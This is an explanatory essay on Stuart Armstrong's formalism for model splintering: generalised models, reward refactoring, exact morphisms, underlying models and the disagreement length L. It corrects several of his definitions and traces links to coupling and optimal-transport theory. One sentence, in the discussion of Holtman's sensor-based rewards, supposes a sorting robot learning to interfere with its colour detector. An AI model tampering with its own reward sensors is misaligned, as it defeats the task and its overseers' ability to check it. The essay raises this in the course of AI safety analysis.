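# Stuart Armstrong's generalised models and imperfect morphisms, a formalism for model splintering

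## What is model splintering, and what is a generalised model?

Model splintering occurs when a concept, or a goal stated in terms of it, breaks down as one model of the world replaces another. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, introduced the term in August 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Over the following year he developed a small mathematical theory of splintering, whose objects are generalised models. These are flexible enough to represent the ideal gas law, quantum mechanics or a factory robot's notion of a cube, so that one can compare any of these with the model that replaces it.

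Armstrong's running example, which he took from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, has two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow in the dark. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. Suppose someone trains a robot on labelled examples to pick out the rubes. While every object is a standard rube or a standard blegg, it makes no difference whether the robot goes by colour, texture or shape. Then a red furred cube arrives, with the colour and shape of a rube but the texture of a blegg. The training does not determine how to classify it, because these properties always agreed in the examples. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, a later post, Armstrong explained that labels such as "happiness" or "human being" describe collections of correlated features, and that splintering happens when those features stop occurring together.

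Armstrong develops the theory over several posts, and the definitions shift a little between them. His sequence *Generalised models* has five posts. The first, on model splintering, dates from August 2020, and a technical companion outside the sequence, dated 27 August, gives the exact definitions. *Generalised models as a category* had appeared by mid-February 2021, and a post on exact relations between models followed on 4 June. The fourth post, *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, appeared on 16 July, although the fifth, *Generalised models*, on imperfect morphisms and entropy, had already appeared on 9 July.

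### Why study the step between two imperfect models?

Armstrong wants to know how an AI's current imperfect model of the world, Mᵢ, relates to the imperfect model that will replace it, Mᵢ₊₁. He thinks this question is more useful than the common one of how close a practical system comes to an ideal.

Armstrong's best argument concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of its observations. If the agent learns that physics is quantum and not classical, it moves weight from programs that mimic classical observations to programs that mimic quantum ones. But it moves weight between programs after every observation, and nothing in the algorithm marks this shift as unusual. A goal stated in classical terms may have just lost its clear meaning (an "ontology crisis"), and the agent has no signal of this. Armstrong grants that, given a rich enough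 set of hypotheses, one can always redescribe the change afterwards as ordinary Bayesian updating. He answers that the old model lacked a feature, and that the hard part was working out what to do about it.

He has other reasons. Ethics has no finished theory that anyone could program, so an AI has nothing to approximate. People have only moral rules of thumb and some sense of what would improve them. An ideal can also be more than a task requires. If a robot's human colleagues remove most of the odd objects, it needs a way to handle the few they miss, but not a theory of what a blegg essentially is. Or the ideal can be too narrow, if physics turns out to allow something its designers ruled out, such as time travel. The AIXI argument seems stronger than these because it concerns something an ideal agent would miss however much computing power it had.

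### Features, worlds, environments and Q

In *Generalised models as a category* a generalised model is a triple, M = (F, E, Q).

F is a set of features. A feature is a name and the set of values it can take, such as "temperature" with the positive numbers, or "room empty?" with true and false. A world specifies which values each feature takes. Armstrong lets a feature take no value in some worlds (a room that does not exist has no temperature) and several in others (a person's "potential running speed" includes every speed up to their maximum). Formally, then, a world specifies whether each value of each feature holds.

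*Generalised models* illustrates this with a toy version of the ideal gas law. With a fixed amount of gas and suitable units, the law is PV = T. Pressure P and volume V are whole numbers from 1 to 4, and temperature T is a whole number from 1 to 16. The features have 4 + 4 + 16 = 24 possible values in total, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, worlds. Most make no physical sense because, for example, they have two pressures at once or no temperature. Only 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 worlds give each feature exactly one value, and 16 of those obey the law.

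Q is a probability distribution over worlds, here giving 1/16 to each of the 16 lawful ones. Predictions are conditional probabilities, Q(A | B) = Q(A and B)/Q(B). Given volume 2 and temperature 4, the pressure must be 2. Given temperature 4 alone, the pressure is 1, 2 or 4, each with probability 1/3. Multiplying all the weights in Q by ten changes none of these predictions, so Armstrong does not require Q to sum to 1. At first he also let Q be partial, because many useful models lack the priors needed for some predictions. The gas law, for example, gives the temperature from the other quantities, but it cannot give the pressure from the volume alone without a prior.

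The names of the features play no role in the formalism. Temperature and the frequency of light both take positive numbers as values, so as sets they are identical. Any connection between a symbol and a real gas must come from Q. Armstrong holds that a Q over a rich enough set of features does much to determine what the features mean. Even if it does, Q can leave some of the meaning undetermined. In the toy model, swapping P and V leaves Q unchanged, so nothing in that model distinguishes pressure from volume.

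The remaining component, E, consists of the environments, the worlds where the model is meant to be valid. For the ideal gas law, these are worlds near standard temperature and pressure. For Newtonian mechanics, they are worlds where relativistic and quantum effects are negligible. In the June 2021 post, Armstrong dropped E as mostly superfluous, since one can extend Q to all worlds by setting it to zero outside E. From then on, a generalised model is the pair (F, Q).

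The pair is enough for the mathematics of relating one model to another, but it blurs a distinction that the triple preserves. A tank of gas at standard conditions that violates PV = nRT is within the law's scope and contradicts it, whereas a tank at enormous pressure is outside that scope, so the law does not apply. The pair gives both cases probability zero. This loss matters for a theory about what happens when a model is used in circumstances it was not built for. The definitions of refinement and splintering below all come from the earlier posts, which still include E.

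### Refinement and refactoring

A refinement is a new model that covers everything the old one covered and is at least as good by some chosen standard. Take an old model M = (F, E, Q) and a new one M* = (F*, E*, Q*). Pick out a part E*₀ of the new environments, and let q be a map that sends each member of E*₀ to an old environment, in such a way that every old environment is the image of at least one new one. This is the "covers everything" half. For the other half, use q to carry the new probabilities back to the old environments:

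Q*₀(A | B) = Q*(q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B)),

where q⁻¹(A) is the set of new environments that q sends into A. M* refines M if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q. Armstrong leaves "at least as good" open; he has in mind some mix of accuracy and simplicity.

The step from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation fits the pattern. The van der Waals equation accounts for the volume that the molecules occupy, which differs from gas to gas, so the new model has an extra feature, molar volume. The map q drops this feature. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure are two environments in the new model, and q sends both to the one old environment, "a litre of gas". A refinement can also add no features. It can keep F and E and improve Q, or keep F and enlarge E, as when a system leaves its training environment for a wider one.

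Now add a goal. A reward function R is a rule that gives each state of affairs a number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible. If someone defined R on the old model, a refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model with

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

Under this equation, the new reward equals the old reward wherever a new environment corresponds to an old one. Problems arise outside E*₀, where the equation does not constrain the new reward.

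Let the old model have only the features "red" and "smooth", with a Q on which an object is red exactly when it is smooth, and let R count the red objects. The new model adds "cube" and "dark" (meaning that the object does not glow). Consider the rewards

R* = α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

where each word stands for the number of objects with that feature. A standard rube has all four features and contributes α + β + γ + δ = 1. A standard blegg has none and contributes 0. Every such mix therefore reproduces the old reward on ordinary stock. On a red furred cube that does not glow, "smooth" drops out and the contribution is 1 − β, which can be any number at all.

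| Reward | Standard rube | Standard blegg | Red furred cube | Blegg painted red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| smooth only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a quarter of each | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

The last row is Armstrong's own example of what a robot might learn. Its colour term has the wrong sign, and no amount of training on standard rubes and bleggs would expose the mistake.

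The example needs a small correction. Armstrong says that q forgets shape and glow, and he lets the new model include blue cubes at probability zero. But q then sends a blue furred cube to the old "blue and furred", where the reward is 0, while "cube only" gives it 1. So "cube only" fails the equation and is not a refactoring. Restricting E*₀ to standard rubes and bleggs fixes this. Even without that restriction, every mix of "red" and "smooth" alone is still a refactoring, and those mixes already give different rewards to the red furred cube.

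### Splintering, and the work that "natural" does

A refinement can be said to splinter R when R has refactorings that disagree on some environment of non-zero probability. Adding features does not by itself cause splintering. If the new model only adds shades, so that some rubes are reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, all the refactorings still agree on everything that can occur. But if the new model includes one red furred cube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, the "red only" and "smooth only" refactorings disagree about that cube, so the refinement splinters R, however improbable the cube is.

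Armstrong shows that this first definition is far too broad. Suppose the new object is a standard rube, which is red, smooth, cubic, dark and full of palladium. Define one reward that counts all red objects and another that counts all red objects except this one. Both match the old reward on the original objects, so both are refactorings, but they disagree about the new rube. On this definition, the reward splinters even when someone adds an exact copy of a training object or lets the training run for a few seconds longer. Since everything splinters, the definition doesn't separate the hard cases from the trivial ones.

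Armstrong's remedy is to allow only natural refactorings, which match the old reward at least approximately and have a simple definition. R splinters when it has several natural refactorings that disagree appreciably. This rule excludes "all red objects except that one" but allows "red only" and "smooth only", so the red furred cube is again a special case. He admits that the wording includes "weaselly terms". Simplicity might mean algorithmic simplicity, roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the reward, and a degree of splintering could replace the yes-or-no verdict, but he does not settle either choice.

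The equation R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) rules out almost nothing, so the selection depends almost entirely on what counts as simple, which in turn depends on the choice of features. Armstrong notes that a model that records temperature directly can give quite different results from one that records only how far the temperature is from the standard. A rule with an exception can also be correct. One reader of the post imagined a factory manager who keeps a rube and a blegg in a display case for visitors. The robot should leave that rube alone, so "all red objects except that one" is the right rule. The exception looks like a trick unless the model has a feature for "on display", which makes it simple.

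Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a common preference for simplicity in machine learning. If two predictors fit the observations equally well, the one with the more compact definition is preferred. This usually picks out the right predictor when there are many observations, especially if some come from random exploration. Armstrong's problem is harder because the old stock contains no object that would separate "red" from "smooth", and the two definitions are equally short.

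The order of the steps also matters. Suppose colour and shape always match in the training environment but vary independently in the general environment, and the model's only feature is colour. If the model is extended to the general environment before shape is added, the reward counts red objects, and adding shape doesn't change that. If both changes happen in a single step, the reward could naturally count either red objects or cubes. The two-step route excludes cubes only because the model had no shape feature when it was extended. Armstrong advises looking for splintering directly from the model of the training environment.

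The same formalism applies to concepts as well as rewards. To test whether a feature splinters, one defines a reward that is 1 when the feature's value is in some range and 0 otherwise, then checks whether that reward splinters. "Total rest mass" splinters in the move from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity. Armstrong's moral examples are looser. Honour once seemed a single thing to those who lived by it, but has since split into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, vengeance and much else. He asks what an ancient Greek AI would have done if Homer had programmed it to increase people's honour. Armstrong's talk slides, *“Generalised” models*, extend the list to most of AI safety, including Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. In this case, the equation "measure used = desired behaviour" holds in ordinary conditions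 and then splinters. A diagnosis that fits so many problems invites suspicion, and Armstrong acknowledged in the opening post that a supposed cure for everything cures nothing.

### The classifier that never changed its model

The sharpest objection in the comments is that splintering differs from out-of-distribution failure, where a machine learning system fails on inputs unlike those it trained on. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs learns to go by colour, so it fails on white cats and black dogs. Its F and Q are still the same, and nobody has refined anything. The commenter concluded that splintering is something a learning system does to itself, whereas moving out of distribution happens to a classifier. The commenter added that in most deep neural networks the set of features never changes.

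The commenter was almost certainly Holtman. The commenter refers readers to section 10.2 of their own paper for symbol grounding (the tie between a symbol in a system and the thing it stands for), and section 10.2 of Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* discusses that topic.

Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one case might well apply to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. One would prevent the first failure by improving the agent's surroundings or having the agent detect when they drift, and the second by changing the learning system to make dangerous refinements less likely. The commenter agreed that the remedies might be much the same once the failure has occurred. Armstrong said he cared most about what an agent could do for itself when it suspected it was out of distribution. He was more definite in a later interview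 on an AI safety podcast, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), where he placed small changes of setting and full changes of ontology on one continuum and said the formalism can capture even the smallest.

The August 2020 definitions partly support Armstrong. Under them, enlarging E without changing the features is a refinement, so the arrival of white cats counts as one. "Black animals" and "cat-shaped animals" agree on the training pictures and disagree on the new ones, just as "red" and "smooth" disagree on the furred cube. But this answer needs E, which Armstrong later dropped. With only the pair (F, Q), the change has to be written as a change in Q, and the classifier's Q did not change. A designer or a monitoring system outside the classifier has to supply the second model and compare the two.

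A further difficulty arises if "natural" means "simple". The features in this example are the pixels of each picture and the labels "cat" and "dog". In terms of pixels, "black" has a very short description and "cat-shaped" a very long one. Colour may therefore be the only natural refactoring, in which case there is no splintering under the definition and the classifier's mistake counts as correct.

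Holtman preferred to prevent reward splintering by design, defining the reward only on features that every later model will keep, namely the readings of physical sensors and the commands to physical actuators. Such a reward stays well defined however the rest of the model changes. But it depends on the readings and commands, not on whether the rubes are sorted correctly. If the colour detector on the belt fails, or the robot learns to interfere with it, rubes can go into the wrong bin while the reward remains well defined.

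## When do two models describe the same reality?

A refinement requires a map that sends each new environment to a single old one. In *Generalised models as a category*, Armstrong replaced this map with a relation between worlds, which is less restrictive, and arranged the models into a category. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, called morphisms. Arrows that meet end to end compose into a single arrow, the bracketing of a longer chain doesn't affect the result, and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing when composed with another arrow. The objects here are generalised models, and the hard part is deciding which relations should count as arrows.

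### Exact morphisms

Take an old model M₀ = (F₀, Q₀) and a new model M₁ = (F₁, Q₁), each with finitely many worlds. A relation r lists the links between old worlds and new ones. A world may have one link, several or none. For a set A of old worlds, r(A) is the set of new worlds with a link to some member of A. For a set B of new worlds, r⁻¹(B) is the set of old worlds with a link to some member of B. The relation is an exact morphism if

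Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) for every set A of old worlds, and

Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B)) for every set B of new worlds.

Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the links. All the probability that flows out of A must arrive in r(A), so r(A) must have at least as much probability as A. It may have more, because links from outside A can also lead into it.

In the toy gas law PV = T, suppose the new model keeps only the temperature, and each of the 16 lawful worlds is linked to its temperature. Three of those worlds have temperature 4 (the pressures are 1, 2 and 4), each with probability 1/16. The relation is exact if the new model gives temperature 4 a probability of 3/16 and treats the other temperatures in the same way. It would not be exact if the new model gave each temperature from 1 to 16 a probability of 1/16. Temperature 4 would then have a probability of 1/16, although the worlds linked to it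 total 3/16. Temperature 7 would also have a probability of 1/16, although no lawful world is linked to it, because 7 is not a product of two whole numbers up to 4.

Exact morphisms compose. Let r run from M₀ to M₁ and p from M₁ to M₂, and let the composite pr link an old world to a world of M₂ whenever some world of M₁ has links to both. Then

Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) ≤ Q₂(p(r(A))),

where the second step applies p's condition to the set r(A). The same argument works in reverse, and the identity arrow links each world to itself.

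Taking A to be all the old worlds, and then B to be all the new ones, shows that the two models must have the same total probability, though that total need not be 1. A smaller set A also has the same probability as r(A) if going forward along r and then back returns exactly A. The three worlds at temperature 4 are such a set. When r pairs the worlds one to one, every set has this property, so Q₀ and Q₁ must be the same distribution under different labels.

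### The underlying model

In June 2021 Armstrong proved that every exact morphism has an underlying model. This model has the features of both M₀ and M₁, so each of its worlds is a pair (w₀, w₁). Its distribution Qᵣ is zero except on linked pairs, and it adds up correctly on both sides:

Σ Qᵣ(w₀, w₁) over all w₁ = Q₀(w₀), and Σ Qᵣ(w₀, w₁) over all w₀ = Q₁(w₁).

Qᵣ(w₀, w₁) is the amount of probability that flows along one link. Armstrong takes the theorem to mean that M₀ and M₁ are "different, consistent, facets" of an underlying reality.

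The proof starts with a rough plan for the flow and then corrects it. Every old world with positive probability has at least one link, since otherwise the first inequality would force its probability to be zero. The rough plan sends all the probability of each of these worlds along one of its links. Some new worlds may then receive more than their own probability, in which case others receive less, because the old and new totals are equal.

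Suppose a new world x receives too much. From x, we follow every link that carries flow back to an old world, then follow all links forward from that old world, and repeat until we reach no more worlds. Let A be the set of old worlds on these routes and B the set of new ones. All the flow out of A goes into B, and all the flow into B comes from A, so B receives exactly Q₀(A). Since B = r(A), the first inequality gives Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(B). B as a whole therefore does not receive too much, but x does, so some other world y in B receives too little.

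We can now shift a small amount ε along the route from x to y. Each old world on the route sends ε less to the new world before it and ε more to the new world after it. The old worlds still send the right totals, and each new world between x and y both gains and loses ε. Only the totals at x and y change, each by ε in the right direction, so the total error falls by 2ε. We can therefore improve any plan that has an error. The possible plans form a closed and bounded set, so some plan has the smallest error, and that error must be zero.

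The theorem is correct, but it is much older than Armstrong's post. A joint distribution with two prescribed marginals (the distributions of its two parts taken separately) is called a coupling, and Strassen's *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965) studies when such distributions exist. Koperberg's *Couplings and Matchings* (2024) gives the version for finite sets. A coupling that puts all its probability on linked pairs exists if and only if P(U) ≤ P′(N(U)) for every set U on one side, where N(U) is the set of worlds with links to U. This is Armstrong's first inequality in different notation. Koperberg points out that when the totals are equal, the inequality in one direction implies the other. For any set B of new worlds, let A be the old worlds with no link into B. All of A's links lead outside B, so the first inequality implies that A's probability is at most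 the probability of the new worlds outside B. Subtracting both sides from the common total gives the second inequality.

Koperberg also shows that the result is equivalent to Hall's marriage theorem, which gives the condition for pairing off two groups of equal size using only permitted pairs. The result also follows from the max-flow min-cut theorem, by which the maximum flow through a network equals the capacity of its narrowest bottleneck. Any standard maximum-flow algorithm will therefore find an underlying model. *Theory Matrix_For_Marginals*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, gives a computer-checked proof using max-flow min-cut. The proof allows any non-negative weights with equal sums, so it covers Armstrong's unnormalised Q directly, and it extends the result to countably infinite sets.

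A coupling establishes less than the phrase "underlying reality" suggests. If r links every old world to every new one, any two distributions with the same total have an underlying model. A model of the weather and a model of a chess tournament then have one in which they are independent. So the existence of an underlying model is informative only when r is restrictive, and the formalism contains no rule for choosing r.

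An exact morphism also doesn't determine the underlying model. Suppose the old model has one feature, texture, with smooth and furry at probability ½ each. The new model has only shape, with cube and egg at ½ each, and both textures are linked to both shapes. For any t between 0 and ½, an underlying model can give probability t each to smooth cubes and furry eggs, and ½ − t each to smooth eggs and furry cubes. Every such t gives the correct probabilities for both textures and both shapes. At t = ½ every smooth object is a cube, as with the standard rubes and bleggs. At t = ¼ texture and shape are independent, and at t = 0 every smooth object is an egg. The probability that a smooth object is a cube is 2t, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Splintering is about correlations of this kind, between the features of the old model and those of the new, and here an exact morphism doesn't constrain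 the correlation at all.

### Why the condition must hold for sets

Armstrong's post of 9 July 2021 restates the two inequalities for single worlds only, which makes them too weak. This looks like a slip, because the post refers to the June definition as "the same conditions".

Suppose the old worlds a₁, a₂, a₃ and the new worlds c, d, e each have probability 1/3, with a₁ and a₂ linked only to c, and a₃ linked to both d and e. Each world passes on its own, since its probability is no greater than the total probability of the worlds linked to it. The worlds a₁ and a₂ each have 1/3 against c's 1/3, and a₃ has 1/3 against 2/3 for d and e together. In reverse, c has 1/3 against 2/3 for a₁ and a₂ together, while d and e each have 1/3 against a₃'s 1/3. But the set {a₁, a₂} has probability 2/3 and links only to c, which has 1/3. No underlying model exists, because c would have to receive all the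 probability of a₁ and a₂, which is twice its own.

The weaker condition is also not preserved under composition. Suppose a coarser model has a world x with probability 2/3, linked to a₁ and a₂, and a world y with probability 1/3, linked to a₃. This relation is exact, but composing it with the three-world relation links x only to c. The composite fails the single-world test at x, because x has probability 2/3 and c has only 1/3. Forming a category therefore requires the condition on sets.

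### Learning a fact is not an exact morphism

*Generalised models as a category* gives Bayesian updating as an example of a morphism. Updating on a fact keeps the worlds in which it is true, with their old weights, and discards the rest. The relation links each remaining world to itself.

This fails the definition given earlier in the same post. If someone using the toy gas model learns that the temperature is 4, three worlds remain, with total weight 3/16. The other 13 have total weight 13/16 and no links, so the first inequality would require 13/16 ≤ 0. Rescaling the remaining worlds to 1/3 each makes the second inequality fail too, since it would require 1/3 ≤ 1/16. Without rescaling, the second inequality holds. In June Armstrong named relations that satisfy only that inequality "right-morphisms", so an unscaled update is a right-morphism. Right-morphisms can lose probability but not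 gain it.

Armstrong's slides from that spring still included updates among the simple examples, but by 9 July he had reclassified them. He now called an update a restriction, a relation that removes worlds, and said that it meets none of his conditions linking r to the probabilities. Instead he defined updates through the inverse relation, requiring that each surviving world come from exactly one old world of positive probability and that no two come from the same one. Updates in this sense form a category of their own. The definition also needs his further requirement that surviving worlds keep their old weights. Without it, someone who learned that the temperature is 4 could put 98% of the weight on pressure 1, and this would still count as an update.

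Other improvements to Q cause similar problems. Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* lists Armstrong's talk at an online meeting of AI safety researchers and category theorists in May 2021. In his slides, Armstrong describes most changes of model as a refinement followed by an improvement. The improvement keeps the features and environments but replaces Q with something more accurate or simpler. An exact morphism along the identity relation requires the two distributions to be equal, so no improvement that changes Q qualifies. Armstrong concludes that changes of environment fit the formalism well, but that improvements to Q are "not integrated" and features are not well integrated either. For these two reasons, he finds changes of model "not so easy to understand", although making them understandable had been one of his four aims.

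Leaving improvements out of the category matters for splintering, because exact morphisms alone cannot make anything new possible. Suppose the new model includes a red furred cube with no counterpart in the old one. An exact morphism requires the cube's probability to be at most that of the empty set, which is zero. The cube's probability must also be zero if r links it to an old world of probability zero. It can become positive only in the improvement step.

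The two inequalities involve only worlds and probabilities, but one construction in the February post also uses features. If the features of both models divide into matching groups, and the environments are all the combinations of values allowed group by group, then separate relations on the groups can be combined into a relation between the models. For example, one group's relation could convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit while another's leaves pressures unchanged. The formalism can also represent Cartesian frames, a theory in which an agent's choice and its environment's choice together determine which world results. In the slides, Armstrong treats the agent's options, the environment's options and the resulting worlds as three features, lets Q be non-zero only on combinations where the two options produce that world, and maps these models onto the Cartesian frames in a way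 that respects composition.

### Six conditions on a relation

Requiring morphisms to be exact also excludes the scientific examples that motivated the theory. Newtonian mechanics and relativity agree only approximately at low energies, and where they differ, relativity is more accurate. The June post used the ideal gas law and a model of bouncing atoms to illustrate exact morphisms. On 16 July Armstrong conceded that no exact morphism connects the two models, because the gas law is an approximation that ignores molar mass, among other things.

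Armstrong's post of 9 July had already set out six conditions of varying strength, to allow for models that correspond imperfectly. Below, a "live" world is one with positive probability.

| Armstrong's name | Condition on r |
|---|---|
| General relation | None |
| Q-relational | Every live old world has a link to at least one live new world |
| Q-functional | Every live old world has links to exactly one live new world |
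| Q-birelational | r and r⁻¹ are both Q-relational |
| Q-preserving | r is an exact morphism |
| Q-isomorphic | r is exact, and r and r⁻¹ are both Q-functional |

The conditions cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. An exact morphism is always Q-birelational, and therefore Q-relational, but it need not be Q-functional. A Q-isomorphic relation pairs each live world of one model with exactly one live world of the other, and the two worlds in each pair have equal probability.

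Armstrong illustrates the conditions with four kinds of relation. A coarsening sends several old worlds to one new world, as when the toy gas model forgets pressure and volume. A refinement, in a narrower sense than before, links one old world to several new ones, as when "a litre of gas" divides into nitrogen and oxygen. An inclusion adds worlds and a restriction removes them. If all the worlds are live, the definitions give these results:

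| Relation | Q-relational | Q-functional | Q-birelational | Q-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | yes | yes | yes | if the sums match |
| Refinement | yes | no | yes | if the sums match |
| Inclusion | yes | yes | no | no |
| Restriction | no | no | no | no |

Armstrong's text differs in one entry, where it counts refinements as Q-functional. They can't be, because the definition allows only one live counterpart and "a litre of gas" has two. The inverse of a refinement is Q-functional.

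A second slip is Armstrong's claim that all six kinds of relation compose, but Q-functional relations need not. Suppose an old world w has links to a live world u and a dead world z in the middle model. Suppose also that u has a link to a live world x in the last model, and z has a link to a different live world y there. Each step is Q-functional, because z doesn't count as a destination in the first step or as a starting point in the second. Yet the composite links w to both x and y. Q-isomorphic relations can fail in the same way. Deleting all worlds of probability zero before composing fixes this, but it leaves only 16 of the toy gas model's 16.8 million worlds. It also removes every world outside a model's scope, because Armstrong, having dropped E, gives those worlds probability zero.

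Whether a change is an inclusion or a refinement can depend entirely on how someone writes r. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong described painting a car a new colour as a mild change with one obvious extrapolation, that it is still a car. The change is a refinement if r links the repainted car to the old model's cars, and an inclusion if r leaves it unlinked. Whoever writes r has therefore already decided whether the new object counts as a car, which is the question the theory was meant to help with.

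Armstrong settled on the Q-birelational condition for the gas law and the bouncing atoms. This condition does not depend on how large the probabilities are, so if one model gives heads a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, linking heads to heads and tails to tails still satisfies it. A separate quantity, the length L(r), measures how far two models disagree.

### Are relations the right arrows?

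In May 2022 a category theorist published a critique of the formalism, written as a final project for a course on AI safety. The critic approves of having Q record a model's predictions and not its equations. Two sets of equations with the same predictions therefore give the same generalised model, and nobody has to choose a notation in advance. The critic argues, however, that none of Armstrong's conditions on morphisms captures the changes of model that matter, as the Bayesian update shows, and that nobody has yet identified the right class of morphisms. Category theory can contribute little until someone does, but one could then hope to prove that a method of updating models is safe under stated conditions, or that it must sometimes fail.

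The critic also finds a mismatch in the definition between Q, which can express connections of any strength, and a relation, which can only permit or forbid a pair of worlds. This is why the underlying model is not unique. When two models contradict each other, it is unclear what a link between their worlds means. Conditions such as Q-functional refer to the probability of individual worlds, so they are no use when a feature like temperature varies continuously and each exact value has probability zero.

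The critic tentatively suggests dropping relations and using the joint distribution itself as the morphism, with Q₀ and Q₁ as its marginals. This works for finite models. To compose two joint distributions, one can multiply Qᵣ(w₀, w₁) by the conditional probability of w₂ given w₁ and sum over w₁. Each morphism then specifies how strongly the features of the two models are connected, so the choice of t in the texture and shape example becomes part of the morphism.

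This way of composing adds the assumption that the first and last models are independent once the middle one is known. For example, going from texture to a model that records only "an object", and then back to texture, makes the two textures independent, although they belong to the same object. A composite relation would merely permit every combination. The proposal fixes the non-uniqueness, but it leaves a more serious gap: it still requires both marginals to match exactly, so it doesn't cover Bayesian updates or other improvements to Q. The critic adds that marginals may not exist when a distribution is only partly defined.

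Armstrong never relied heavily on category theory. In a footnote to the February post, he wrote that he was "not fully sold" on it, though he later commented that fitting the models into a category had shown him how to connect them by general relations. When a reader offered to work out the category's structure, Armstrong evidently replied that he would first try to resolve practical questions of model splintering and then see whether the formalism was useful for them.

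## How is the disagreement between two models measured?

Newtonian mechanics and relativity cannot both describe the same reality exactly. At 1% of the speed of light, their values for a particle's kinetic energy differ by less than one part in ten thousand, but at 90%, relativity gives more than three times the Newtonian value. An exact morphism therefore cannot describe the step from one theory to the other. For imperfect relations like this one, Armstrong defined the length L(r), which measures the size of the error.

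### The length of a relation

Take two models with distributions Q₀ and Q₁ and a relation r between their worlds. Now change the distributions to Q′₀ and Q′₁, so that r becomes an exact morphism between the changed models. The cost of doing this is the sum of all the absolute changes:

Σ |Q₀(w) − Q′₀(w)| + Σ |Q₁(w) − Q′₁(w)|.

L(r) is the smallest total change in probability that makes r an exact morphism. For any relation r, L(r) is zero exactly when r is already an exact morphism, and reversing r does not change L(r). If the two models have the same worlds and r links each world to itself, L(r) is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each world. For example, if two models of a coin give heads probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, L(r) = 0.98 + 0.98 = 1.96, close to the maximum of 2 for distributions that sum to 1.

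An equivalent form is easier to calculate. When r is exact between the changed models, their underlying model describes a flow of probability along the links. Suppose this flow takes more from some old world than Q₀ provides, and cut it back by the excess, δ. The cost on the old side falls by δ, and the cost on the new side rises by at most δ, so the total doesn't rise. The same trimming works for new worlds that receive more than Q₁ allows. What remains is a flow of some size m that stays within both distributions. It leaves |Q₀| − m unused on the old side and |Q₁| − m on the new side, where |Q| is the total weight of Q. The cheapest change therefore comes from the largest such flow, m(r):

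L(r) = |Q₀| + |Q₁| − 2m(r).

This argument is standard in optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves a general version by the same trimming, with one penalty for moving probability and another for each unit left unmatched. L is the case in which the penalty is 0 for moving along a link, 2 for moving anywhere else, and 1 for each unmatched unit.

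In the earlier three-world example, a₁ and a₂ link only to c, a₃ links to d and e, and every world has probability 1/3. At most 1/3 can flow into c and at most 1/3 out of a₃. So m(r) = 2/3, and L = 1 + 1 − 4/3 = 2/3.

A theorem in Koperberg, a version of Strassen's theorem that allows a shortfall, gives another way to calculate L. It implies that, for distributions summing to 1, L is twice the largest amount by which any set A of old worlds violates Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)). The worst set here is {a₁, a₂}, which has probability 2/3, while c has probability 1/3, so L is 2/3. Any flow gives an upper bound on L and any set gives a lower bound, so when the two bounds agree, they equal L.

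L also depends on scale, because Q need not sum to 1. If one model has total weight 1 and another is the same model with every weight multiplied by ten, they make identical predictions, yet L between them is 1 + 10 − 2 = 9. L measures disagreement only if both models are first scaled to the same total.

### Errors over several steps

Armstrong's main reason for calling L a length is that it obeys a triangle inequality. If r runs from M₀ to M₁ and p from M₁ to M₂, then

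L(pr) ≤ L(r) + L(p).

He proves this for birelational relations, in which every world of positive probability in either model is linked to a world of positive probability in the other. His proof keeps the middle model fixed and changes only the outer two, which is possible only if each world of positive probability in the middle model is linked to such a world in both outer models.

The flow formula shows that the inequality needs no such condition. A largest flow along r and a largest flow along p each use part of the weight of each middle world. If the two parts total more than that world's weight, they overlap by at least the difference, and the overlapping weight can flow from M₀ to M₂. Summing over the middle worlds gives m(pr) ≥ m(r) + m(p) − |Q₁|, and substituting this into the formula for L gives the triangle inequality for any two relations.

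The inequality depends on defining exact morphisms by sets of worlds. Under the weaker condition on single worlds, the three-world relation and the relation that leads into it from the coarser model with worlds x and y would both have length 0, but their composite would have length 1/3.

The triangle inequality matters because people usually revise models in stages and compare each version only with the one before. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show what can go wrong without it. They start with a model of a room with two air conditioners, delete the influence of one on the temperature, and then delete the influence of the other. They measure each error with both machines at their top setting, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common information-theoretic measure of how far one distribution is from another. The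 two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the error from the first model to the last is 1.52. The first model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest reading, and the last gives 0.01%. Rischel and Weichwald also construct cases in which each step's error is arbitrarily small but the overall error is arbitrarily large.

KL divergence is also less suited to splintering because it can be infinite when one model gives positive probability to something the other rules out, such as a red furred cube, while L stays finite. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) gives a more recent measure of error between causal models. When that measure is based on total variation, which is half the sum of absolute differences in probability, the error over several steps is likewise at most the sum of the errors at each step, provided the interventions at the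 different levels match up.

### Dividing the error between the models

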